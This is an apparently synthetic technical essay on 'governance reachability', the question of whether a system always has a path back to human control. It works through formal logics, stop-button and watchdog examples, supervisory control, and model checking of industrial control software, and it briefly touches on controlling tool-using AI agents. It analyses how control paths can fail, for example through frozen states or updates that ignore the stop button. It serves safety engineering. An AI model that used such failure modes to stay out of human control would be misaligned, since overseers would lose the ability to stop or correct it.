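# Governance reachability: can a system be guaranteed always to have a path back to human control?

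## What it means to claim that people can always regain control

Governance reachability is the claim that, whatever state a system gets into, some path leads from there to a state in which people control it. The term has no settled definition, but logicians and engineers have studied similar properties for decades under other names. Logicians write such properties as formulas about what can happen over time, control engineers design components that keep a way back open, and specialists in vehicles and robots compute the positions that a machine can reach.

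People disagree about how far such a claim could hold for AI. The University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019) starts from the view that human control of AI and autonomous systems is "always possible", then asks what form that control takes and how anyone can be assured of it. *Fundamental Controllability Limits*, a research agenda on the Alignment Forum, seeks theorems about the limits to controlling artificial general intelligence by any method. It is hard to tell how much the two conflict until "always" and "control" are defined.

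### A machine with a stop button

Industrial machines, for example, have a red emergency stop button. Under the international standard for the button, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), a single human action must trigger the stop. The function must be "available and operational at all times" and must override every other function in every operating mode. After someone presses the button, the stop must hold until a person resets it by hand, and the reset alone must not start the machine. European Union law includes much the same requirements.

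Even for emergency stops, "always" has exceptions, because ISO exempts hand-held machines and machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. Stopping a machine also doesn't have to mean cutting all its power. A magnetic chuck, for example, may have to stay on so that it doesn't drop the workpiece it is holding. "Control" is limited too, because the button lets a person stop the machine but not steer it or undo what it has done.

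To check a promise like this, engineers list the states that the machine can be in. A state describes the system at one moment, in as much detail as the analysis needs. A step is a single move from one state to another, and the states and steps together form a transition system. *Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers* (2026) writes this as $S=(X,X_0,U,\Delta)$, where $X$ is the set of states, $X_0$ the starting states, $U$ the inputs, and $\Delta$ the steps that each input allows. Suppose a robot arm in a packing plant has five states and starts in Idle.

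| State | What happens in it | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | The arm waits for an operator's instruction | Running |
| Running | The arm works through its program | Stopped, Updating |
| Updating | The controller loads new software and ignores the button | Running, Frozen |
| Frozen | The update has failed; the arm holds still and the controller ignores all input | none |
| Stopped | Someone has pressed the button; nothing moves before a reset | Idle |

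A state is reachable if some sequence of steps leads to it from the start, and all five states here are reachable. The table is a model, a simplified description of a real arm. The specification is the requirement to check the model against, for example that from every reachable state, some sequence of steps leads to Idle or Stopped. The arm fails this requirement because no step leads out of Frozen.

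With five states, anyone can see this at a glance. For larger systems, a program can build the whole graph of states and search it. *Reachability problems for communicating finite state machines* describes this exhaustive method as settling every reachability question, "at least in principle", if the number of states is finite.

Whether a state passes also depends on which specification is used. The Updating state meets the one above because the arm can go on to Running and from there to Stopped. Updating would fail ISO's rule because a person who presses the button during an update gets no response.

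### Safe is not the same as under human control

The frozen arm harms nobody and may well be in a safe state, which *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) defines as one in which a system "does not pose an unreasonable risk". But the arm is not in a human-controlled state, meaning one in which a person's commands, and not the system's own choices, determine what the system does next.

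An aircraft in cruise shows the difference more clearly, because nobody can make it safe by switching it off. The lecture slides of HPI's *Dependable Systems Course* (2014) rate a failure that stops the system as benign for a train and catastrophic for an aeroplane in flight. Hermann Kopetz, a writer on real-time computing cited by Stolte and colleagues, explains that a safe state is a property of the object being controlled, not of the computer controlling it. Whether the computer can safely be switched off therefore depends on whether that object can stay still.

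Safety can even require taking control away from a person for a while. When an F-16 fighter is about to hit the ground, its automatic ground-collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, takes over from the pilot and flies a recovery manoeuvre. The requirements that *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists for the system include a way back to human control. The recovery must not leave the aircraft in an uncontrollable state, and the pilot must be able to interrupt a manoeuvre and to turn the system off.

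Automated cars raise the same issue after they have stopped. When such a car cannot go on, regulations require it to move to a "minimal risk condition", such as a halt on the road shoulder. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, note that this is the least risky state available at the time, which may still be unsafe. Reaching it also does not put a human in control, because a remote operator still has to understand the situation inside and around the car, check that the cause of the stop has gone, and approve or devise a way back into traffic. Their list of nearly 30 reasons for such a stop includes loss of the radio connection, in which case the operator may be unable to command the car at all.

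### Control rather than oversight

The claim that people can always regain control concerns a more immediate kind of control than the boards, audits and regulators that the word "governance" suggests. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight, which laws and standards often conflate. Control acts before or during operation, through technical or operational means such as a programmed limit or a person with a stop command. Oversight happens afterwards or at the level of policy, through means such as an audit, an accident report or an appeal against an automated decision. The paper uses a definition of control from the management literature, "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action".

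Under this division, governance reachability is a claim about control. A bank that discovers a fraudulent transfer and reverses it has exercised oversight, even if it could never have stopped the transfer. Manheim and Homewood note that oversight meant to prevent harm does depend on control, since an alarm prevents harm only if someone can act on it. They add that some processes run too fast for any person to step in. Their example is a car's fuel injection, for which engineers have to set limits in advance.

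### The opposite use of "reachability"

Some recent papers on AI governance use "reachability" for nearly the opposite concern. Basir (2026), in *AI Social Responsibility as Reachability*, calls a system responsible if and only if no sequence of its steps leads to an inadmissible configuration, such as irreversible harm or the erosion of oversight. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *AI Space Physics*, use "reach" to mean what an organisation built from AI agents could do to the outside world within a fixed number of further steps. They want a recorded decision whenever that reach might grow, for instance when an agent gains a new tool, even if nothing outside has changed yet. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) formally defines governance as the requirement that every action an AI system takes in the world pass through a checkpoint. A system could meet that requirement even if nobody were able to take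 control of it.

Write $R$ for the reachable states, $B$ for the harmful ones and $H$ for the human-controlled ones. The two requirements are then:

- avoidance: $R \cap B = \varnothing$, so the system never enters a harmful state;
- recovery: from every state in $R$, some sequence of steps leads to a state in $H$.

Neither avoidance nor recovery implies the other. If a guard keeps people away from the robot arm, the arm may never hurt anyone, but it still fails recovery because of the Frozen state. A press that can crush a hand but then stops when someone pushes a button passes recovery and fails avoidance.

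The requirements can also conflict. Removing steps from a transition system never breaks avoidance, because it cannot make new states reachable, but it can break recovery if an interlock that blocks a dangerous movement also blocks the only way back. That is a good reason to check both together, as engineers do in supervisory control, the study of components that restrict what a system may do next. *A Supervisory Control Algorithm Based on Property-Directed Reachability* (2017) states both requirements: no sequence of events leads to a forbidden state, and from every reachable state the system can still reach a state that the designer has marked as a goal. For governance reachability, the marked states would be the human-controlled ones.

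### Four things a claim has to state

Anyone who claims that people can always regain control of a system should specify the model, the set of human-controlled states, who chooses each step, and which faults the claim allows for.

A claim that people can regain control from every state depends on what the model counts as a state. For an AI agent that calls software tools, the natural choice is the whole transcript so far, which can grow without limit. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) replaces the transcript with a short list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent can write files. This assumes that, given those facts and the next action, nothing else in the transcript affects what follows. One action, HALT, hands control to a person and ends the episode safely, but no action, not even HALT, leads out of a harmful state. Under this definition,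 if the agent can reach even one harmful state, there is no guarantee that it will avoid harm or that people can always regain control. In reality, a person might take over after the damage and still limit it.

Deciding which states count as human-controlled takes judgement. Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, give an autonomous cyber-defence agent four control states: advisory, reversible automated action, high-impact automated action, and halt. Advisory qualifies because the agent proposes actions and a person approves them. Halt, which suspends the agent and reduces its authority, qualifies if only a person can lift it. But a person's presence is not enough. Manheim and Homewood use the phrase "veneer of human oversight" for systems in which someone approves a decision that the computer has already made.

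The claim also needs to state how long people keep control once they regain it. The reachability controllers in *Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers* must bring the system to a target set in finite time, but the system can do anything after that. If the target were human control, a system could meet the specification by giving people control for an instant and then carrying on as before. ISO's stop, by contrast, holds until someone resets it.

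Whether people can regain control also depends on who chooses each step. A path from Updating to Stopped exists, but the person at the panel cannot take it alone, because the software has to finish its update first. In supervisory control, such steps are called uncontrollable, meaning that a supervisor cannot disable them. In practice, it can be unclear who chooses. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) compares sources on who brings an automated car to its minimal risk condition. One standard names no actor, a technical report gives the job to the automated driving system, and a third source gives it to a separate system.

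Whether people can always regain control can depend on which faults the analysis assumes. Frozen is in the table only because the table allows for a failed update, and without that row the arm passes. Stolte and colleagues argue that a label such as "fail-safe" holds only for stated combinations of faults, and that one combination outside the list is enough to invalidate it for the whole system. Car engineers regularly assume one fault at a time. With ten distinct possible faults there are $2^{10}=1024$ combinations, counting the case of no fault, and the single-fault assumption covers 11 of them. Many of the rest may be very unlikely, but a claim that people can "always" regain control includes them. Assumptions can also stop being true after the analysis is finished. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a vehicle that pulls over and waits for instructions, which works while someone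 is on board to notice but not after the operator switches to deliveries with nobody inside.

### Proofs, computations, trials and field records

Four kinds of evidence can support such a claim, each with a different weakness. A proof derives the property from the model's definitions and can cover infinitely many states, but it applies to the real system only as far as the model fits. A computation examines one particular model and often finds concrete mistakes, but even an exhaustive check covers only that model. *Analysing the Control Software of the Compact Muon Solenoid Experiment* (2011) describes a check of software that runs a particle detector at CERN. The check found a component that could not enter its OFF state from any of its other states. A trial tests the real machine, its surroundings and its operators together, but only under conditions the testers choose. In the flight tests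 reported in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), a filter on an F-16 altered the pilot's commands when they would have broken limits on altitude, g-force or position. Those flights are evidence about staying within limits, and testing the pilot's way back to full control would need a different design. A field record includes surprises that no tester would have planned, but only those that happened to occur. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots in 12 F-16s since the fleet began using it in 2014. In each of those cases the machine took over from a person. To support governance reachability, a record would have to count the times when a person needed to take over from the machine and was able to.

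## Definitions: a path exists, a person can force it, it happens in time

During the robot arm's software update, there was a path to the Stopped state, but the person at the panel could not take it until the software finished. Whether that person could "regain control" during the update depends on what the phrase means. A machine with four states is enough to distinguish the possible meanings.

| State | What happens in it | What can follow |
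|---|---|---|
| $A$ | The machine works autonomously | $H$ if a person presses stop; otherwise $A$ or $U$ |
| $U$ | A software update runs and ignores the stop button | $U$, $A$ or $F$ |
| $F$ | The control link has failed | only $F$ |
| $H$ | A person's commands determine what happens | $H$, or $A$ if the person hands the work back |

The machine starts in $A$ and can reach all four states. Pressing stop in $A$ always leads to $H$, even if the machine was about to begin an update. $F$ has a step back to itself because the logics below deal with runs that never end.

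### A path exists

The weakest version is the path property: from every reachable state, at least one sequence of steps leads to human control. Logicians write it in computation tree logic (CTL), which Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson proposed in 1981 to describe the tree of possible futures that branches out from a state:

$$\mathsf{AG}\,\mathsf{EF}\,\mathit{human}$$

The proposition *human* is true in $H$ and false elsewhere. The other letters are operators, not states. $\mathsf{A}$ means "on every path" and $\mathsf{E}$ "on at least one path"; $\mathsf{G}$ means "at every state along the path" and $\mathsf{F}$ "at some state along it, now or later". *The Modal Logic of Abstraction Refinement* (Piribauer and Zschuppe, 2026) defines $\mathsf{AG}$ through its opposite, so the formula can be read as "no path leads to a state from which human control is unreachable".

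To check the property, a program works backwards from the human-controlled states. Let $\mathrm{Pre}(W)$ be the states that have at least one step into the set $W$. Then compute

$$W_0=\{H\},\qquad W_{i+1}=W_i\cup\mathrm{Pre}(W_i)$$

until nothing changes, and check that the final set includes every reachable state. On a finite model this always ends, because every round except the last adds at least one state.

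In the example, the first round adds $A$, because of the stop button, and the second adds $U$, because an update can return to $A$. The third round adds nothing. $F$ is reachable but not in the set, so the path property fails. The sequence $A, U, F$ is a witness that an engineer can replay.

A watchdog, a timer that acts when an expected signal stops arriving, can repair this. If it detects the failed link and switches the machine to a local panel with a person at it, the only step from $F$ now leads to $H$. The first round then adds both $A$ and $F$, the second adds $U$, and the property holds. A watchdog that only cut the power would put the machine in a safe state without giving anyone control.

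### Nonblocking and home states

Control engineers call the path property nonblocking when the human-controlled states are treated as the "marked" states. In *Compositional and Abstraction-Based Approach for Synthesis of Edit Functions for Opacity Enforcement* (2019), Mohajerani, Ji and Lafortune call a state coreachable if some sequence of events leads from it to a marked state, and a system nonblocking if every reachable state is coreachable. Supervisory control applies this requirement to the "closed loop", the machine and its supervisor running together, as in *Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors* (2020).

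A second match comes from Petri nets, which model a system as tokens in places and transitions that move, create or consume those tokens. A marking, or state of the net, is the number of tokens in each place, so a net with an unlimited queue of jobs has infinitely many states. *Decidability Issues for Petri Nets* (2024) defines a home state as a marking that is reachable from every reachable marking. A home space is a set of markings such that, from every reachable marking, the net can reach at least one marking in the set. The path property holds exactly when the human-controlled states form a home space. *Invariants and Home Spaces in Transition Systems and Petri Nets* (2023) extends the definition to any model with a graph of reachable states.

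In *On the Home-Space Problem for Petri Nets and its Ackermannian Complexity* (2022), the property appears as an inclusion between two sets,

$$\mathrm{Post}^*(X)\subseteq\mathrm{Pre}^*(H),$$

where the left side contains everything reachable from the starting states $X$ and the right side everything that can reach $H$. This is the same check as before, but on an infinite net the rounds of predecessors may never end. The paper proves that an algorithm can still settle the question when $X$ and $H$ are semilinear, roughly meaning that they follow regular, repeating patterns. The cost can grow faster than any fixed tower of exponentials.

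A system that can always get back to each of two sets of states may not always be able to get back to a state in both. *Semiflows, Home Spaces, and Home States* (2025) gives an example of two home spaces whose overlap is not a home space. Suppose a drone can always get back to a state with a working radio link, and can also always get back to a state in which it accepts commands. If it accepts commands only while the link is down, nobody can ever command it. $H$ therefore has to consist of the states where everything needed for control is true at once.

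Freedom from deadlock is weaker than the path property. It requires only that some transition can always occur, so two programs that send each other messages forever would satisfy it without ever handing over to a person. The path property follows if the handover is a transition of the net and, from every reachable marking, some sequence of transitions makes the handover possible.

### A person can force it

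With the watchdog in place, the machine has the path property, but the path out of $U$ depends on a choice the machine makes. If the update never ends, a person can keep pressing stop without effect. Enforceable control rules this out by requiring that, from every reachable state, a person has a plan that leads to human control whatever the system and its surroundings do.

CTL cannot express this distinction in general, because it has no notion of who chooses. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman (2002), in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, extended it to games in which every player picks a move at each step and the moves together determine the next state. In their logic, known as ATL, $\langle\!\langle P\rangle\!\rangle\,\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{human}$ is true in a state if the players in the group $P$ have a strategy that reaches human control against anything the others do. Enforceable control is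 then

$$\mathsf{AG}\,\langle\!\langle \mathit{person}\rangle\!\rangle\,\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{human}.$$

Alur and colleagues give the example of a protocol that kept the memory caches of the Gigamax multiprocessor consistent. Engineers had required, in CTL, that a processor could always eventually read and write. A processor could meet this requirement, which Alur and colleagues call "collaborative possibility", even if it needed all the others to cooperate. The ATL version, "adversarial possibility", guarantees access no matter what the other processors do.

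The backward computation now adds a state to the set only if the person has a move for which every response leads into the set. In the machine with the watchdog, it adds $A$ and $F$ in the first round. It never adds $U$, because the next step from $U$ may lead back to $U$. The person can get control from the starting state by pressing stop immediately, but enforceable control must hold from every reachable state. It fails because the machine may reach $U$ if the person lets it work for a while.

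If the update is limited to three steps, the model needs a separate state for each step, so $U_1$, $U_2$ and $U_3$ replace $U$. After $U_3$, the machine must go to $A$ or $F$.

| Round | States added | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $H$ | a person already has control |
| 1 | $A$, $F$ | the stop button works in $A$; the watchdog acts in $F$ |
| 2 | $U_3$ | every next step leads to $A$ or $F$ |
| 3 | $U_2$ | every next step leads to $U_3$, $A$ or $F$ |
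| 4 | $U_1$ | every next step leads to $U_2$, $A$ or $F$ |

Every reachable state is now in the set, so a person can always force a return to human control. The round number also gives the longest possible wait, which is four steps for someone who wants control just as an update begins.

This computation takes time proportional to the size of the game, although the number of states usually grows exponentially with the length of the system's description. For goals of this kind, the resulting plan needs only a fixed instruction for each state, so the person doesn't have to remember how the machine got there. The person does need to know which state the machine is in, and the problem becomes much harder when that is hidden.

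The four-step result also assumes that the stop button takes effect before an update that begins at the same moment. Supervisory control makes no such assumption. According to *Scaling GR(1) Synthesis via a Compositional Framework for LTL Discrete Event Control* (2025), it has no turns and the environment "may win all races". If updates could go first here, the machine could begin one just before each press took effect, return to $A$ three steps later, and do the same at the next press. The path property would still hold, but enforceable control would fail. A button that stays pressed until someone resets it, as ISO requires, would solve this, provided the controller checked the button before starting another update.

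### Why inevitable control is the wrong target

The choice of group in ATL also shows how the versions relate. If $P$ contains everyone, including the machine, then $\langle\!\langle P\rangle\!\rangle\,\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{human}$ means the same as $\mathsf{EF}\,\mathit{human}$. If $P$ is empty, it means the same as $\mathsf{AF}\,\mathit{human}$: control arrives on every path, even if nobody tries to bring it about. Applying this to every reachable state gives

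$$\mathsf{AG}\,\mathsf{AF}\,\mathit{human},$$

which is stronger than enforceable control and usually unwanted. The machine with the three-step limit fails it, because the machine can keep working in $A$ for as long as nobody presses stop. That is what an autonomous machine is for. To pass, it would have to hand over again and again whether or not anyone wanted control.

*A Supervisory Control Algorithm Based on Property-Directed Reachability* draws the same distinction in supervisory control, between a nonblocking system, which can reach a marked state, and a live one, which will return to a marked state infinitely often. A regulator might reasonably want liveness for periodic check-ins with an operator, but that would be an additional rule about how often people must take part.

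### It happens in time

Bounded-time control is enforceable control within a stated number of steps or a stated time. On a finite model like this one, enforceable control always has some bound, because each round of the computation adds at least one state, but the bound may be too large. The example meets a requirement of four steps but not three.

The bound can disappear when the analysis relies on fairness, the assumption that the system does not ignore any option forever. Suppose an engineer replaces the three-step limit with the assumption that no update lasts forever. A person can still force a return to control, but there is no limit on how long it may take. The result can also depend on which kind of fairness is assumed. In another example from Alur and colleagues, a train requests permission to enter a crossing, and a controller can grant, deny or delay the request. Under strong fairness,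 a controller with infinitely many opportunities to grant a request must eventually grant one, so the train can get in. Under weak fairness, the controller must grant a request only if the opportunity stays open continuously. It can therefore keep the train out forever by denying every request, since each denial closes the opportunity until the train asks again.

A bound in steps gives a bound in seconds if each step has a time limit. If each update step takes at most 30 seconds, and the watchdog and the stop button each take at most 10, the four steps take at most 100 seconds. In *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, Leslie Lamport (2025) represents time in such models as a variable called *now*. He expresses a deadline by not letting *now* pass it until the required step has happened.

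This is sound as a description of a system that meets its deadlines, but conflicting deadlines in a model can stop time from advancing. The claim "nobody waits more than 100 seconds for control" would then be true only because the 100 seconds never pass. An analyst can rule this out by checking that time can always advance. *Proving Possibility Properties* (Lamport, 1998) treats this as a possibility property, so a claim about deadlines can depend on a claim about what remains possible.

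### With what probability

Sometimes a person cannot force an outcome and the machine cannot prevent it either. Alur and colleagues describe a game in which two players choose between two moves at the same moment, and the outcome occurs only if their choices match. An operator and a drone would be in this position if each picked one of two radio channels. If the operator chooses by coin toss each time and the drone cannot predict the result, they make contact within $k$ attempts with probability $1-2^{-k}$, whatever the drone does.

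The probabilistic version of the claim covers such cases. Given a stated plan for the person, it requires that from every reachable state, human control arrives within $k$ steps with probability at least $p$:

$$\mathsf{AG}\;\mathbb{P}_{\ge p}\big(\mathsf{F}^{\le k}\,\mathit{human}\big).$$

Suppose the machine has the watchdog and no limit on updates. At each step, an update continues with probability 0.5, returns to $A$ with probability 0.4 and fails with probability 0.1, and the person presses stop whenever the machine is in $A$. From $U$, the machine returns to human control within $k$ steps with probability $1-0.5^{\,k-1}$, which is 87.5% for four steps and about 99.9% for eleven. An endless update is still a path in the model, but it has probability zero. Without the watchdog, the claim fails for every positive $p$, because the machine cannot leave $F$.

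In a finite model where every step has a fixed positive probability, the path property implies that human control eventually arrives with probability 1. But the wait could be millions of years, and the result depends on the steps being random. If the machine chooses its steps and can keep prolonging the update, human control may never arrive, even though a path to it always exists.

### Why one recorded run cannot refute the path property

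Linear temporal logic (LTL), another widely used logic, describes single runs. A system satisfies an LTL formula if every one of its runs does. No LTL formula is equivalent to $\mathsf{AG}\,\mathsf{EF}\,\mathit{human}$, as a small example proves.

No LTL formula holds for exactly those machines that have the path property. Suppose a machine starts in $A$ and at each step either stays there or moves to $H$, where it remains. It has the path property, and one of its runs is $A, A, A, \ldots$ Removing the stop button, which is the move from $A$ to $H$, leaves only this run, so the machine loses the path property. Any LTL formula that is true of all the original machine's runs is also true of $A, A, A, \ldots$, and so of the machine without the button.

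A year-long log of a machine working in $A$ is equally consistent with a machine whose stop button nobody pressed and a machine with no stop button. Lamport notes that one run can show that something is possible but not that it is impossible, since another run might contain it. A log in which someone presses stop and gets control shows that there is a way out of $A$, but it is no evidence about $F$ if the machine never entered $F$. Even a log of a machine stuck in $F$ for a month does not strictly refute the path property, because an untried step might have led out. To settle whether a path exists, an engineer has to examine which steps $F$ allows.

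Bounded-time control is easier to test once the person's plan is fixed. For example, the claim "if someone holds the stop button down for four steps, the machine reaches $H$ within those steps" applies to each run separately, so one logged failure refutes it.

Lamport thinks people want this second sort of claim. In a later comment on *Proving Possibility Properties*, he considers the requirement that a bank customer be able to withdraw money from a cash machine. It should mean that a customer who presses the right buttons must receive the money. Requiring only that the customer could get the money is too weak, since a meteorite could hit the machine and leave the cash within anyone's reach. The path property has the same weakness, because a modeller could satisfy it by giving every state a step in which a technician happens to walk in and take over.

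The path property is therefore too weak an assurance for an operator. It is more useful when it fails, because without a path to human control, no plan for regaining it can succeed. Lamport also recommends checking possibility properties to find mistakes in a model. For example, a model of a cash machine is wrong if it makes it impossible for anyone to press a button.

### Lamport's method of proof

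On an infinite model, the backward computation may never finish, and someone has to write a proof instead. The logic that Lamport uses, the Temporal Logic of Actions, describes single runs and so cannot state the path property directly. His method gets round this by proving something stronger about a restricted version of the system. To prove that a condition $P$ is always possible:

1. Choose some of the system's allowed steps, called $M$, that lead towards $P$, and a fairness condition that keeps those steps happening.
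2. Prove that $P$ becomes true again and again in any run that follows these restrictions from some point on.
3. Prove that every finite beginning of a run of the original system can continue in a way that follows them.

Whatever has happened so far, the system could still behave in the helpful way and reach $P$, but the proof does not assume that it will.

Lamport's example has two whole numbers, $x$ and $y$, that both start at 0. Each step moves $x$ up or down by 1 or, if $x$ is 0, may move $y$ up or down by 1 instead. There are infinitely many states, and the aim is to prove that $y=17$ is always possible. The helpful steps move $x$ to 0 and then move $y$ towards 17. A system that keeps taking these steps reaches $y=17$ from any pair of numbers.

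For the machine with the watchdog and unlimited updates, the helpful steps are $U$ to $A$, $A$ to $H$ and $F$ to $H$. Without the watchdog, no choice of helpful steps works, because the machine cannot reach $H$ after the history $A, U, F$.

Lamport also proves that the method is relatively complete, meaning that if $P$ is always possible, the method can prove it, provided the necessary facts about individual steps can be expressed and proved. The proof assigns each state its distance from $P$ in steps and treats a step as helpful if it reduces this distance by one. A state's distance is the number of the round in which the backward computation would have added it. The 2025 book gives a simpler version of the method in which fairness conditions alone replace the restrictions.

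### What survives when a design becomes a program

Engineers often prove a property of a design and then implement it with a program that usually does less than the design allows. For example, the design might let an update continue, return to work or fail, while the programmer writes an updater that retries a broken download forever. The design permits every run of this program, so if the design never enters a harmful state, neither does the program. But the program lacks the design's path property, because a design that includes the watchdog has two routes from $U$ to human control, one through $A$ and one through $F$, and the program has neither.

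Simplifying a model causes the same problem in the other direction. An abstraction merges many states into one, and the merged state gets every step that any of its members had. Merging $A$, $U$ and $F$ from the original machine produces a single state, "not under human control", which has a step to $H$ because $A$ had one. The two-state model therefore passes, even though the original machine can still get stuck in $F$.

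Piribauer and Zschuppe study how the truth of CTL formulas changes as merged states are split up again. Formulas about all paths stay true once they are true, but formulas that require a path to exist may not. For some infinite systems, further splitting can always make certain CTL formulas true and can always make them false again. For the opposite direction, *A Formal Development Cycle for Security Engineering in Isabelle* (2020) contains a machine-checked theorem that if a path to some state exists in the detailed model, one also exists in the abstract model. The path property combines a claim about all reachable states with a claim that a path exists, so in general it does not carry over in either direction.

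One way to deal with this is to use an abstraction that keeps two sets of steps, those that a merged state may take and those that it must be able to take. A path to human control then counts only if every step is in the second set. Another way is to require the program to allow the same possible behaviours as its specification, a relation called bisimulation. That would rule out the updater that retries forever, but also many harmless simplifications.

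Enforceable control is more robust to restrictions on the machine, because a person's plan that works against everything the machine might do still works when the machine can do less. A design that permits an endless update already lacks enforceable control, so the updater that retries forever is not a counterexample.

The same holds when engineers connect a component to a larger system. Alur and colleagues point out that a component analysed alone may have a path to some state, but lose it once other components restrict what happens. If the component can force that state, it can still do so in the larger system. For human control, this reasoning applies only if the person's own moves also remain available. If a programmer leaves out the code that responds to the stop button in $A$, a proof about the design does not show that pressing the button will work.

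## Exhaustive checking of industrial control logic

A proof about a design does not rule out mistakes in the program, such as missing code for the stop button, so engineers also check the programs themselves. They use model checkers, which automatically examine every state a model can reach. In chemical plants, nuclear plants and particle accelerators, these checks have found operator commands that have no effect and signals that can freeze forever. None of the studies discussed below proved that a person could always regain control of a whole plant.

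### Chemical plants at Dow

*Application of Formal Verification and Falsification to Large-Scale Chemical Plant Automation Systems*, by Rawlings, Wassick and Ydstie, came close to testing the path property on industrial software. It analysed the control programs of two production units at the Dow Chemical Company, using a method that checks simultaneously whether the system always avoids some states and whether others always remain reachable.

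Programs like these often run on programmable logic controllers (PLCs), industrial computers that operate valves, pumps and motors. A PLC repeats a simple loop: it reads its inputs, runs the program once and sends out the results. This makes it easy to turn the program into a transition system. The variables that the program sets form the state, the variables that it only reads are inputs, and one pass through the loop is one step. A one-line program for handing a machine to an operator might be:

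`manual := (manual OR request) AND NOT release`

This program has two states and four combinations of inputs, so its transition system has eight steps. In general, if $s$ is the list of yes-or-no variables and $r$ the list of readings, the program is a function $g$ that gives the next state:

$$s^{+}=g(r,s).$$

The model contains no chemistry, so it allows any sequence of readings, even one in which a reactor goes from cold to hot and back between passes. As with other abstractions, any state that is unreachable in the model is also unreachable in the plant, but some paths in the model may not exist in the plant.

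The method can therefore only disprove, not prove, that a state always remains reachable. Even finding that the model gets stuck is not enough to disprove it, because this might happen only after a sequence of readings that the real plant could never produce. Rawlings and colleagues solve this with an algorithm from supervisory control. They treat each reading as an event that a supervisor could block, much as the chemistry rules out some readings. The algorithm looks for a restriction on the readings that would satisfy the requirement. If none exists, the plant violates the requirement whatever its chemistry, and if one does, the result is "unknown".

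Their example is a small batch reactor with four modes: Reset, Heat, React and Cool. The reactor can reach all four from its starting state, but it cannot return from Cool to Reset, so it can make one batch and never start another. The return requires a variable showing that the reaction is complete, but the program sets that variable only in React mode, and the variable is always false in Cool. Restricting the readings does not help, because the reactor still either never reaches Cool or reaches it and cannot get back to Reset.

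The test would be weaker if manual mode were the only state that had to remain reachable. If a program had a state with no way back to manual mode, the algorithm could satisfy the requirement by blocking the readings that lead to that state, and would return "unknown". Requiring automatic mode to remain reachable as well would let the test catch a program in which every route into automatic mode cuts off the way back to manual.

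### State explosion

The smaller Dow unit, a wash tank, has 236 yes-or-no variables and 22 operating modes. The larger, a batch reactor, has 752 variables and 53 modes. Each extra variable doubles the number of possible states, which is known as state explosion. A computer that examined a billion states per second would need just over a year for 55 variables:

$$\frac{2^{55}}{10^{9}}\approx 3.6\times10^{7}\text{ seconds}.$$

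It would take more than $10^{54}$ years to check the wash tank's $2^{236}\approx1.1\times10^{71}$ combinations. Many of those combinations may be unreachable, but nobody knows which before the search.

Symbolic model checkers work with sets of states instead of listing states one by one. Many store each set as a binary decision diagram, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions that merges identical parts. A panel with 100 switches has about $1.3\times10^{30}$ states in which at least one switch is on, but the diagram for this set needs only 100 questions. If switch 1 is on, the state is in the set; if not, check switch 2, and so on. The backward search for states that can reach human control operates on these diagrams, adding huge numbers of states in one operation. Some sets have no small diagram, so the search can still run out of time or memory.

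Rawlings and colleagues also simplified the model for each requirement. They kept the variables that affect the requirement most directly and replaced more distant ones with free inputs. Their tools could handle about 150 variables at a time, but in the full programs each variable depended on an average of 570 other quantities in the wash tank and 2,462 in the reactor. With the largest models they could manage, the checks took an average of 44 seconds per variable for the tank, or about 3 hours in total, and 56 seconds per variable for the reactor, or about 12 hours in total.

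The checks found 15 variables in the tank and 10 in the reactor that could get stuck permanently at one value. All 10 in the reactor and 5 in the tank were constants that the programmers had set deliberately. The other 10 in the tank appeared only in the larger models, and none was an error. The checks also found 94 cases of logic that had no effect on the program's behaviour.

A stuck variable would be serious if it controlled the switch to manual mode. But the study reports testing whether operating modes remain reachable only in the small example, not in the Dow units, so the Dow results don't establish a path to human control or to a safe state. They do show that engineers can check real programs of this size for permanently stuck signals.

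### Operator commands in nuclear plants

VTT, a Finnish research centre, has used model checking on nuclear control software since 2008. In *Model-Checking I&C Logics*, VTT's Antti Pakonen reported 66 confirmed design issues by 2020. By the time of his doctoral thesis, *Practical solutions for the model-checking of fault-tolerant instrumentation and control system logics* (2025), VTT had found over a hundred in nuclear and rail projects. He notes there that model checking has found errors even in designs that had already gone through rigorous testing.

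*Examples of I&C design issues found with model checking*, a collection he last updated in May 2026, gives simplified versions of 22 cases. Engineers draw these programs as diagrams of function blocks, such as timers, memories and logic gates. The block and state counts in the five cases below are for the original models.

| What goes wrong | Blocks | Reachable states | Requirement that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
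| Changing from one switch to the next disconnects all three backup subsystems | 49 | $9.9\times10^{14}$ | $\mathsf{G}\,\neg(\mathit{INH}_1\wedge\mathit{INH}_2\wedge\mathit{INH}_3\wedge\mathit{One\_INH})$ |
| Turning several switches at once disconnects several channels | 118 | $2.2\times10^{24}$ | $\mathsf{G}\,\neg(\mathit{INH}_1\wedge\mathit{INH}_2)$ |
| Ending ON and STOP together leaves a function active | 29 | $4.3\times10^{11}$ | $\mathsf{G}(\mathit{ON}\wedge\mathsf{X}\neg\mathit{ON}\rightarrow\mathsf{X}\neg\mathit{ACTIVE})$ |
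| Missing a five-second window leaves an output on forever | 17 | $1.4\times10^{6}$ | $\mathsf{AG}\,\mathsf{EF}\,\neg\mathit{ACT\_A}$ |
| Rapid back-and-forth commands freeze a signal | 34 | $2.2\times10^{7}$ | $\mathsf{AG}\,\mathsf{EF}\,\neg\mathit{DONE}$ |

$\mathsf{X}$ means "in the next processing cycle", and $\mathit{INH}$ means that an operator has disconnected, or inhibited, a subsystem or channel.

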